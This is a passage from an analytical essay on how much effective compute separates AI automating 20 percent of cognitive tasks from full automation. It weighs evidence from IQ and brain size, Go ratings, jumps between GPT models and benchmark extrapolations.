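Real people with these scores have brains much closer to average size. The correlation between brain size and IQ is 0.24, so people who score 155 have brains only about 10 percent larger than average, and most of their advantage must come from something other than size. Low scores often have a medical cause. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that more people score below 70 than a normal distribution predicts, and attributes this to disabilities that impair the mind.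 Someone with an IQ of 45 is therefore a poor model for a healthy mind with less computing power.

Other comparisons also suggest that a larger brain doesn't always bring greater ability. The German medical news site DocCheck notes that men have larger brains than women on average but no advantage in general cognitive ability, and that people with megalencephaly, an abnormally large brain, generally score below average. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) warns against treating brain size as a direct stand-in for human intelligence. Extra size may still help when the rest of the design suits it. Davidson notes that it might be more useful in AI than in people, because AI developers can adjust their algorithms as they enlarge a model.

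The reviewer of his draft accepted the IQ evidence as a lower bound, though possibly a very loose one. IQ is useful here because it covers many kinds of thinking and doesn't improve much with practice. Jobs also differ in the rough minimum IQ they require, and people with an IQ of 85 can earn money at some of them. But two tasks that require the same IQ may differ greatly in how hard they are for a machine, so automating all tasks should take more compute than going from low to high IQ alone.

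Davidson similarly thinks the brain-size calculation alone implies about one OOM, but raises his best guess to two or three because AI's abilities are so uneven. He gives this evidence a weight of three out of five, slightly more than he gives the animal comparisons.

### How much compute separates amateurs from champions at Go

Games offer a more direct way to relate human skill to compute, because people and programs can play each other and be rated on the same scale. On the usual scale, Elo, a player with a 400-point lead has about ten-to-one odds of winning. Davidson puts the best Go player in the world at about 3,800 Elo and an intermediate amateur about 2,800 points lower.

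He compares this range with results from AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself. From graphs in DeepMind's paper, he estimates that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 Elo points. The calculation is:

doublings needed = Elo range ÷ Elo gained per doubling

OOMs needed = doublings × 0.3

Gaining 2,800 Elo points takes four doublings at the faster rate and about nine at the slower one, or roughly one to three OOMs. However, the gap concerns paid work, and intermediate amateurs aren't paid to play Go, so Davidson also tries starting at 2,400 Elo, just below the professional range. The remaining 1,400 points take 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

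Greenblatt infers an even steeper rise from one of the training runs. Between hours 15 and 40, the program went from 2,400 Elo, about the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4,000, somewhat above the best. Compute grew slightly less than threefold, so the program gained more than 1,100 Elo points per doubling. Greenblatt estimates that this improvement equals about 1.9 SDs among Go players, or roughly four SDs per OOM of compute.

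Greenblatt gives several reasons to discount this figure. A program halfway through a training run is not the best that developers could have made with the compute spent so far, so progress within one run can look misleadingly fast. The final AlphaGo Zero had a larger network and trained for longer, and it seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. The program also searches through possible continuations before each move, and Greenblatt thinks the gain might be closer to one SD per OOM without this search. His overall range for AlphaGo Zero is two to four SD per OOM.

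The reviewer's more basic objection was that the range of human skill at a single task may have nothing to do with the gap. AI had already gone from beginner to champion in some fields when it had barely started in others. A player's level also depends on motivation and years of practice, so the distance between an amateur and a champion partly reflects how people spend their time. The reviewer concluded that evidence like this could make the gap look far too wide or far too narrow.

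Go shows how much compute can separate mediocre from excellent performance on one task once a training method works. The gap between 20 percent and full automation also depends on how much more compute some tasks need than others, and a single game provides no information about that.

### How long AI took to cross other human ranges

AI has taken decades to cross the human range in some fields, whereas we might expect it to have crossed quickly in most fields if one or two OOMs were usually enough. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, found that computers took around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at chess and over 30 years at Go. In image classification, where a program has to name what a photograph shows, they took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

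The video game StarCraft falls in between. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. The starting point is uncertain because the game's built-in computer player had information that human players lack.

To roughly convert these times into compute, suppose that computing power per dollar doubled every two years and nothing else improved.

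| Field | Range crossed | Years | OOMs from cheaper computing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 | 7.5 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 | Over 4.5 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 | 3.2 |
| Image classification | Untrained to trained human | 3 | 0.5 |

Accounting for higher spending and better algorithms would raise the figure in every row. The largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about 0.9 OOMs a year. At that pace, the three years for image classification would correspond to nearly three OOMs rather than half an OOM.

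Even without these additions, the figure for Go is well above Davidson's one to three OOMs. This is partly because the historical range starts with beginners rather than intermediate amateurs, and partly because for most of the period programmers had no method that kept improving with more compute. AlphaGo Zero had such a method, so it needed far less additional compute to cover much of the same range. Effective compute assumes the algorithms of a fixed year, so Davidson's measurement is closer to the gap as defined. But the history shows that the gap can be much larger when some tasks still lack a good method.

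The older cases are also hard to convert into training compute. Classic chess programs used most of their computing power to choose moves during a game, and many had no training in the modern sense. The dates can be unreliable too. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, developers tested some programs only against expert humans, so it is unclear when those programs passed beginners or average players.

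### How fast AI climbs the human scale

Language models take many of the same exams as people, so we can compare their progress with the spread of human scores. Greenblatt does this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by converting each model's percentile into standard deviations (SDs), assuming human scores are normally distributed. The 50th percentile is the average, the 84th is one SD above it and the 98th is two, so moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile counts as the same amount of progress as moving from the 84th to the 98th.

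GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by these margins:

| Exam | Improvement |
|---|---|
| SAT (US college entry), reading and mathematics | 0.5 SDs |
| GRE (graduate entry), quantitative | 1.0 SD |
| LSAT (law school entry) | 1.2 SDs |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 SDs |
| AP Calculus (advanced high school mathematics) | 1.9 SDs |

The average is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, which gives about one SD per OOM. He warns that this could be far off in either direction. For instance, GPT-4 was close to the maximum score on the verbal part of the GRE, so the exam may understate its improvement.

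Contest results are similar. Greenblatt compared the later OpenAI models o1-preview, o1 and o3 on the programming site Codeforces and AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students. Each model was about one SD better than the one before. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar. He means compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. If compute for the earlier stages did not grow as much, total training compute rose less than tenfold at each step, and the gain per OOM of total compute was more than one SD.

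Greenblatt also makes his own estimate from brain size. One SD of brain volume is associated with about 0.3 SDs of IQ, and a tenfold increase in volume is 20 SDs, so it should add about six SDs of IQ. This gives six SDs per OOM of training compute if compute grows in proportion to brain size, and three if it grows with the square of brain size, as under compute-optimal scaling. He also considers that larger brains might have disproportionately many synapses. If the number of synapses grew with the square of brain size, the estimate would again fall from six SDs to three.

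Davidson's 110 IQ points are 7.3 SDs (110 ÷ 15), and his narrower span of 55 points is 3.7. Dividing each span by these rates gives the gap:

| Basis | SDs per OOM | Gap, IQ 45 to 155 | Gap, IQ 70 to 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams and contests | 1 | 7.3 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs |
| Greenblatt's overall guess | 1.2 | 6.1 OOMs | 3.1 OOMs |
| AlphaGo Zero, low | 2 | 3.7 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs |
| Brain size, compute-optimal | 3 | 2.4 OOMs | 1.2 OOMs |
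| AlphaGo Zero, high | 4 | 1.8 OOMs | 0.9 OOMs |
| Brain size, proportional | 6 | 1.2 OOMs | 0.6 OOMs |

The same range of human ability can therefore span about six OOMs or little more than one. Greenblatt's overall guess of 1.2 SDs calls for some caution because he made it for a future in which AI has taken over AI research, and he assumes that part of each OOM goes into making models cheaper and faster. Still, the guess is close to what he found for exams and contests, and he gives the brain-size evidence little weight.

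### Why the brain and AI figures disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from extrapolation. Human brains vary so little in size that even a weak correlation with IQ implies a very large IQ gain when extended to a tenfold increase in size. If extra size helps less beyond the human range, or if health and other factors explain some of the correlation, six SDs per OOM is far too high. The figures for language models need much less extrapolation because developers did increase compute about tenfold.

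Both figures could also be right, if brains gain more from extra compute than today's AI does. Greenblatt expects AI's gains from extra compute to move closer to the brain's as AI improves, at least once it is well beyond human level. If he is right, developers would cross the later part of the gap with less compute than recent progress suggests.

AI's uneven abilities are a further reason, and *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* shows how much they matter by comparing single test questions with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use for AI. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10 to 90 percent over about 50 IQ points, while AI's success on a typical benchmark rises from 10 to 90 percent over about one OOM of effective compute. In the paper's estimate, one OOM is therefore worth about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs, though the value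 could be anywhere from 25 to 100 points. At 50 points per OOM, Davidson's 110 points would take 2.2 OOMs.

A commenter on the post objected that designers deliberately mix easy and hard problems so that a benchmark stays useful for a while. The width of the climb would then depend on their choices and be weak evidence about intelligence. This seems a serious problem for the estimate, which the author describes as rough.

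The post also cites results from complete IQ tests, which suggest a slower rate. The TrackingAI project gives models questions that are not online, to reduce the chance that the models saw the answers in training. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. The author estimates that effective compute grew by about one OOM a year, so each OOM brought 1 to 1.3 SDs. This agrees well with Greenblatt's exam results.

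The author thinks this underestimates how fast AI is gaining intelligence, because some questions are much harder for AI than for people and slow the rise in the total score after AI has mastered the rest. But those questions should count when estimating the gap, because AGI has to do the hardest tasks too. The slower rate, 15 to 20 points per OOM, is therefore more relevant. At that rate, Davidson's wider span takes 5.5 to 7.3 OOMs and his narrower one about three to four.

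Even these figures depend on the assumption that an IQ score means the same for AI as for a person. Davidson's narrower span ends at 125, the score at which a human mind could supposedly do every cognitive task. AI reached that score in 2026 but was still much weaker than human professionals at some kinds of work.

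## What the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and beyond suggest

Another way to estimate the gap is to compare AI models with one another instead of with people. If we know how much better a model became when its developer used far more compute, we can ask how many more improvements of that size AI needs to cross the gap. Davidson did this with OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He guessed that two more jumps like that one would be enough, which comes to about five orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, and then reduced the estimate to four.

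### The two-jump estimate

GPT-3 took roughly 100 times as many operations to train as GPT-2, and the *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that its algorithms were also about three times as efficient. Together these make a 300-fold increase in effective compute, or 2.5 OOMs. Davidson had tried both models and thought the difference was large. His "extremely rough sense" was that once AI could readily perform 20 percent of language tasks, it would need about two more improvements of that size to perform all of them:

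2 jumps × 2.5 OOMs per jump = 5 OOMs

Davidson cut this to four because OpenAI trained GPT-3 under the older scaling rule, which favoured model size over data. With compute-optimal scaling, the same improvement would have taken less compute. Better prompting and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) might reduce the compute needed even further. These methods came after 2020, but the cut still fits an estimate measured in 2020-FLOP because he gives his imagined developers of 2020 two to five years to experiment, long enough to find a better balance of size and data.

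His best guess from this estimate and the one OOM he got from Go is about five OOMs, with four as a soft lower bound. This is higher than either estimate because he expects AI to need more compute to master every kind of work than to master one. He gives the evidence a weight of three out of five.

### What each generation could do

The compute figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 below are Epoch AI's, as cited in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Epoch AI also publishes estimates for later models. It considers its figure for xAI's Grok 3 fairly precise, and its figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 less so.

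| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ | Write a few plausible sentences; answer very easy questions about a text | Count to five reliably; summarise an article much better than three random sentences from it would |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Write several coherent paragraphs, correct grammar, produce simple marketing copy | Go much beyond basic arithmetic and very simple code |
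| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Write and debug complicated code; beat most high school students in exams | Do real software engineering without extra tools (it solved about 2 percent of one set of tasks) |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (a guess from test scores) | Beat OpenAI's earlier chat models in many respects | Keep up with models that reason at length |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Score slightly higher than GPT-4.5 on a broad set of tests | Stand out clearly from models with much less compute |
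| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Come close to the best models of the time | Clearly beat smaller models such as Claude Opus 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Undisclosed; probably less than GPT-4.5 | Beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search | Solve most problems on the hardest tests |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Undisclosed | Lead on nearly all the tests its developer reported, including software engineering and office work | Match professionals at some kinds of work |

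Public data on training compute has not kept up with the best models. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic did not disclose Claude Fable 5's size, training data or training methods. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from more than a year earlier. The strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and the later versions of Claude Fable, therefore provide evidence of what AI can do but little evidence of how much compute that takes.

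### How well people judge the size of a jump

The two-jump estimate depends on Davidson's impression of two models that were both far less able than a person. He worries that people notice differences between such systems less easily than differences between systems near their own level. If so, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was larger than it looked, and an equally large step near human level would seem bigger. Fewer than two such steps might then be enough to get from 20 percent to full automation, which would make the gap narrower than five OOMs.

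Someone who judges progress by how impressive a model seems could also underestimate how much remains before it can do all the work. A model's first coherent paragraph is striking, whereas a fall in its error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent is easy to miss in casual use. Yet an organisation may be unable to hand over a task until errors are that rare.

A numerical scale is less dependent on impressions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models had obtained on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the difficulty of the benchmark:

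score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 percent, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability on a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because most models share some benchmarks with other models, the fit can place them all on one scale, even if no single test covers both the weakest and the strongest.

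The method uses no information about training compute, so researchers can use its results to check how capability changes with compute. Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 126.2, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5. The index does not include GPT-2 or GPT-3, so it cannot measure the jump that Davidson started from.

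Even a good scale leaves the main question open. Ho and colleagues point out that people who have used two models may still have only a vague idea of what a model two such jumps ahead could do. Davidson's estimate requires this kind of judgement, and when he made it, no one had seen AI that could do 20 percent of language tasks.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of pre-training

Most of the compute for GPT-4 went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 had considerably more pre-training than GPT-4 but was not a reasoning model, so it is a fairly direct test of what larger scale alone can do.

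Many people found the improvement disappointing. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) says that neither GPT-4.5 nor Grok 3 seemed much better than models with far less compute, though GPT-4.5 beat other OpenAI models in many respects. It suggests several causes. OpenAI probably did not apply reinforcement learning effectively to such a large model. Grok 3 probably had weaker algorithms than its rivals and seemed too small for its training compute. Developers may also have been running short of good training text.

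The last possibility matters most for the gap. If good text is running out, each further OOM of pre-training will bring less improvement than the one before, and two more jumps could require far more than five OOMs. Weak reinforcement learning would not have this effect, since developers could fix it at the next attempt.

But GPT-4.5 was also a smaller step than people may have expected. Redwood Research treats it as perhaps the only model at the time with clearly ten times GPT-4's effective compute. That is one order of magnitude, or 40 percent of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 on a log scale. GPT-4.5 should therefore have been a noticeable but modest improvement by the reasoning behind the two-jump estimate, and it was.

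GPT-4.5's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it was three times GPT-4's, but inferred this from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the method on models with known training compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The bigger problem here is that using the estimate to measure how much compute improves benchmark scores would be circular, because the estimate was derived from those scores.

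### Why GPT-5 is harder to interpret

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained each numbered GPT generation with around 100 times more compute than the last, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Another hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 but still beat it at many tasks. New post-training methods that teach a model to reason at length let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

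GPT-5 was typical of leading models. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Redwood Research attributes most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 to algorithms. It thinks a model trained with GPT-4's compute and 2025 algorithms would not have been much worse than o3, a leading reasoning model of that year.

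This is compatible with Davidson's estimate, because effective compute includes better algorithms. But the more progress comes from algorithms, the harder the estimate is to test. To measure GPT-5's effective compute directly, someone would have to train an equally capable model with 2020 algorithms, which nobody can do. Researchers have to infer it from GPT-5's performance instead, so using that figure to show that performance rises steadily with effective compute would be circular.

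### Whether each OOM brings the same improvement

Davidson counts each jump as 2.5 OOMs, which assumes that equal multiples of compute bring equal improvements. Meta's Llama 3.1 models allow a cleaner check of this assumption than the GPT models because one developer trained three sizes with similar methods, and Epoch AI knows the compute for each. The table uses Epoch AI's index scores to compare them with several steps at other companies.

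| Comparison | Increase in compute | Gain in index points | Points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 0.9 OOMs | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion parameters | 0.8 OOMs | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 1 to 1.5 OOMs (effective) | 13 | 9 to 13 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 1 to 2 OOMs (effective) | 11 | 6 to 11 |
| Best models since late 2024, per year | About 1.1 OOMs (effective) | 14 | 13 |

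The increase for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is Greenblatt's estimate. The upper figure for GPT-4.5 assumes ten times the raw compute of GPT-4 and two years of algorithmic progress at threefold per year. The last row uses the growth rate of effective compute from the 2025 revision of Davidson's model.

One OOM added about 10 points in most of these cases. The largest Llama model gained much less, which could be a sign of diminishing returns. However, the scores are imprecise enough that the true gains could easily be equal. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 104 to 121 for the smallest model and 125 to 131 for the largest.

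Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The speedup came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, but growth in raw training compute did not accelerate to match. Either algorithms began to improve faster or each OOM of effective compute became more valuable, and we can't tell which from the index.

Equal gains on the index need not mean equal gains in usefulness either. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, so a steady rise in points meant a compounding rise in task length. How much more paid work AI can do as a result depends on how many jobs consist of tasks of each length.

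In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson cites market estimates of AI revenue that he considers unreliable. In these estimates, the value AI adds doubled about every two years, a period in which the largest training runs grew by about one OOM. If every OOM doubled the amount of work AI could do, going from 20 to 100 percent would take only 2.3 OOMs, because 20 doubled 2.3 times is about 100. If the last tasks are much harder than the rest, the doubling will stop well before 100 percent and the gap will be wider.

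### From language tasks to all cognitive tasks

The two-jump estimate covers only language, while the gap covers all cognitive tasks. Davidson thinks this makes the estimate only somewhat too low, since most cognitive work is language or resembles it. That seems fair for office work, but his definition of cognitive tasks also includes the mental part of physical jobs such as plumbing. GPT-2 and GPT-3 worked only with text, so their progress is almost no evidence of how much compute that work requires.

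Progress also differs between kinds of computer work. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. They take this as weak evidence that companies concentrate on different abilities. A jump in overall capability may therefore combine a large improvement in one kind of work with a small one in another, and full automation depends on the kind that improves least.

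### Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner looked at a longer period, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He estimated that raw compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and that better algorithms added 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He compared the resulting progress to going from a preschooler to a smart high school student, though he called the comparison highly imperfect. He expected 3 to 6 more OOMs by the end of 2027, most likely about 5, and argued that a second jump of this size could well lead to AGI.

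Aschenbrenner's five OOMs cover a different range from Davidson's five. They start from GPT-4, which Davidson would have placed well below the 20 percent mark, so part of the range falls before the gap begins. They also end sooner, because by AGI Aschenbrenner meant AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he allowed that robotics might take longer.

Aschenbrenner and Davidson also count algorithmic progress differently. Aschenbrenner leaves out what he calls "unhobbling", changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step, using tools and learning from human ratings. He thinks the gains from these changes were at least roughly as large as those from compute and other algorithms. Davidson's effective compute is meant to include all of these gains. In Davidson's unit, the distance from GPT-4 to Aschenbrenner's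 AGI could be closer to ten OOMs than five.

Some of Aschenbrenner's predictions can already be checked. He expected raw compute to grow by about half an OOM a year. Grok 4 used 24 times as much as GPT-4, or 1.4 OOMs more, after a little over two years, which is slightly faster than he predicted. He also expected chatbots to become agents that carry out long tasks. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 can use tools, adjust how long it reasons and divide work among parallel agents.

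He predicted that in 2027 a leading company would be able to train a model as good as GPT-4 in a minute. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects one Microsoft site to have enough computing power for over 225 such runs a month by the end of that year, or about one every 192 minutes. If algorithms improve threefold a year from GPT-4's release until then, they will be almost 200 times as efficient, which reduces the time to about one minute. In practice, developers could not spread a single run over a whole site so efficiently, but the prediction about total computing power looks sound.

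Aschenbrenner was less accurate about where the improvement would come from. He expected raw compute to account for about half of his five OOMs, yet most of the leading models up to late 2025 used little more raw compute than GPT-4. His forecast of AGI by 2027 still has a year left. AGI by then would support his estimate of the distance only if effective compute had also grown by about as much as he expected.

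### What would confirm or refute the guess

Claude Fable 5 scores 36 points higher than GPT-4. At 10 points per OOM, that is a gap of 3.6 OOMs, or about one and a half of Davidson's jumps. Growth of 1.1 OOMs a year between the two releases gives the same figure. The uncertainty is large, since the lowest rate in the table above would make the gap eight OOMs and the highest would make it fewer than three.

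Whether this counts against the two-jump guess depends on when AI reached the 20 percent mark. If GPT-4 had reached it in March 2023, progress of 1.1 OOMs a year would bring AI to 100 percent of language tasks by about October 2026 if the gap is four OOMs, or by late 2027 if it is five. The four-OOM estimate would already look too low. But Davidson expected the 20 percent mark to require more than 10²⁷ 2020-FLOP, and probably more than 10²⁸. GPT-4's training comes to only about 6 × 10²⁶ 2020-FLOP, assuming algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

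If AI instead reached the mark with GPT-5 in August 2025, the guess implies that, at the same pace, AI will be able to do all language tasks between early 2029 and early 2030. The gap is wider than Davidson thought if AI still can't do some common kinds of language work after five more OOMs, and narrower if it can do all of them after one or two.

For this to be a real test, someone has to establish when AI reaches 20 percent automation without looking at how the forecast turned out. Otherwise, anyone defending the forecast can move the starting date. The test also needs an estimate of effective compute that doesn't come from the models' scores, and developers now publish too little about their training for outsiders to make one.

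## How much compute separates solving easy and hard benchmarks

The jumps between GPT models show how much AI improves overall as compute grows. The gap also depends on how much more compute the hardest tasks need than the easiest ones, and most measurements of this come from benchmarks. Davidson uses benchmarks to estimate a gap of about five orders of magnitude (OOMs). He gives this evidence a weight of four out of five, the highest for any evidence that produces its own estimate of the gap.

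Benchmark results can show two kinds of compute gap. The gap within a benchmark is the extra compute it takes to go from a low score to a nearly perfect one. The gap across benchmarks is the extra compute it takes to go from solving the first benchmark in a set to solving the last. Davidson's estimate uses the gap across benchmarks, because AI goes from 20 percent to full automation by mastering one task after another. But the gap within a benchmark determines how much compute it takes before a task counts as mastered.

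### The climb on a single benchmark

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as training compute grows, starting near the level of guessing, rising quickly in the middle and flattening near the top. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reports this pattern for BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad collections of tests, across 36 model sizes and five orders of magnitude of compute.

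The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (x − m)))

Here x is compute in OOMs, m is the point where the score is 50 percent, and s is the steepness. Solving for x gives the distance between any two scores p and q:

OOMs from p to q = [ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) − ln(p ÷ (1 − p))] ÷ s

Suppose going from 10 to 90 percent takes four OOMs, so that s is about 1.1. The climb from 20 percent then depends heavily on where it ends:

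| From 20 percent to | OOMs |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3.3 |
| 95 percent | 3.9 |
| 99 percent | 5.4 |
| 99.9 percent | 7.5 |
| 99.99 percent | 9.6 |

Near 100 percent, each tenfold reduction in the remaining errors takes another 2.1 OOMs of compute, and the curve never reaches 100 percent. If the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform follows a curve like this, the gap has no definite size without a cut-off for full automation. Davidson's "practically all" tasks could mean 95 percent or 99.9 percent, and the gap is nearly twice as large at 99.9 percent.

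The estimate for the last few OOMs also depends on the formula, and the data do not show which formula is right. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted their benchmark scores about equally well. The two formulas give similar results in the middle of the range but differ near the top. If going from 10 to 90 percent takes four OOMs, then on the straight line going from 20 to 100 percent also takes four, and the last 10 points take half an OOM. On the logistic curve, no amount of compute is enough to reach 100 percent.

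A curve can also flatten well below 100 percent. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to success rates in reinforcement learning and estimates the curve's ceiling. If a training method has a ceiling of 80 percent, more compute will not take it to 99 percent, so developers need a better method. The better method counts as extra effective compute only if 2020 algorithms could have reached the same score with enough compute.

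The climb also matters because some jobs tolerate far more errors than others. Davidson gives the example of drafting an email and driving a car. Suppose people will hand over email drafting at a success rate of 80 percent and driving at 99.9 percent. Even if AI reached 50 percent on both with the same compute, driving would take five OOMs more compute than email drafting on the curve above. If every task had the same cut-off and steepness, the climb would cancel out and only the spread would matter.

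### Finnveden's extrapolation

Davidson's figure for the spread comes from Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had tested GPT-3 and seven smaller models on benchmarks in 11 categories, including translation, factual questions, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result. Where human scores were available, he assumed the best achievable result was about 5 percent above them.

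Finnveden plotted these scores against each model's error in predicting text, then used the scaling laws of the time to estimate how much compute would reduce the error to any given level. Plotting the scores against model size would have been misleading, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text. This was far more than the small models needed and made them unusually good for their size.

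He extended the trends with both straight lines and S-shaped curves. He thought straight lines would probably be too optimistic above 90 percent, because progress tends to slow near the maximum score. S-shaped curves seemed a more sensible middle guess, though more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it. He concluded that AI would probably come close to the best achievable scores with five to six orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices.

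Davidson estimated the compute gap between easy and hard benchmarks from Finnveden's graphs. With straight trend lines, passing 90 percent on the last benchmark takes about four orders of magnitude more compute than on the first. With S-shaped curves, the gap is about five orders of magnitude.

Both figures leave out the benchmark on which GPT-3 did worst, Adversarial NLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement fits a description. Its makers had people write questions that fooled a language model, trained a new model on those questions, and then had people try to fool that one, for three rounds. GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on it, so there was little trend to extrapolate. Including it would probably have widened the spread. But both figures include text completion, which is almost exactly what GPT-3 learned to do in training. Without it, Davidson puts the spread at about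 four OOMs.

He then made two adjustments:

4 OOMs − 1 (compute-optimal scaling) + 2 (greater variety of real work) = 5 OOMs

The subtraction has a clear basis, since Finnveden used scaling laws that overstated the compute needed for a given improvement. The addition, which supplies two of the five OOMs, is a guess. Davidson reasons that designers choose benchmarks to suit current models, whereas nobody chose the tasks in the economy that way, and many of them involve more than language. That seems right, but he doesn't calculate how large the adjustment should be. He treats three OOMs as a lower bound and eight as plausible.

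### How the extrapolation turned out

GPT-4 provided an early test of the extrapolation in 2023, although OpenAI reported its scores on only four of the benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than extrapolated on school science questions and about as expected on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a description of an everyday event continues. It did worse on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. On average, it was close to the trend.

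The forecast of near-perfect scores also looks reasonable. Five to six OOMs above GPT-3 is about 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ 2020-FLOP. If GPT-4 used 6 × 10²⁶ and effective compute then grew by 1.1 OOMs a year, developers reached the bottom of that range in autumn 2024 and the top in autumn 2025. Ho and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 and o3, which came out in December 2024 and April 2025, would both probably ace WinoGrande. This check is rough because it relies on an estimated growth rate and a judgement about one benchmark.

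WinoGrande also shows how much extra compute it can take to get from guessing to solving a single benchmark. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP. Their scores were already rising on eight other benchmarks, but they averaged only 50.8 percent on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-4 used over five OOMs more compute and still scored below Finnveden's trend.

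Finnveden expected that developers could easily adapt a model with near-perfect benchmark scores to customer service, personal assistance and routine research help, but that it would probably be unable to automate most economic activity. AI has so far developed much as he expected. The best models of 2026 far surpass GPT-3 on such benchmarks but still cannot match professionals at some kinds of work. If AI can solve every benchmark in the set well before it can do all cognitive tasks, the set does not extend to the upper end of the gap. The spread in compute across the benchmarks is then a sample of how much tasks differ in difficulty, and the gap could be much wider.

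### Climbs on newer benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index places benchmarks on the same scale as models. To convert distances on that scale into compute, we need to know how many index points an OOM is worth. Ho and colleagues estimated this on the original version of the scale by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

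The constant b rises as algorithms improve, while k measures the gain from compute alone. The estimated k is 0.18 for the first LLaMA models, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. One OOM of compute therefore adds ln 10 × k, or 0.28 to 0.46 units of capability.

GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which corresponds to a gap of 2.3 to 3.8 OOMs. They are 24 points apart on the current index, so each OOM corresponds to about 6 to 10 points. The conversions below use 10 points, a round figure that fits most comparisons between model generations. Using 6 points instead would make every distance in OOMs two-thirds longer.

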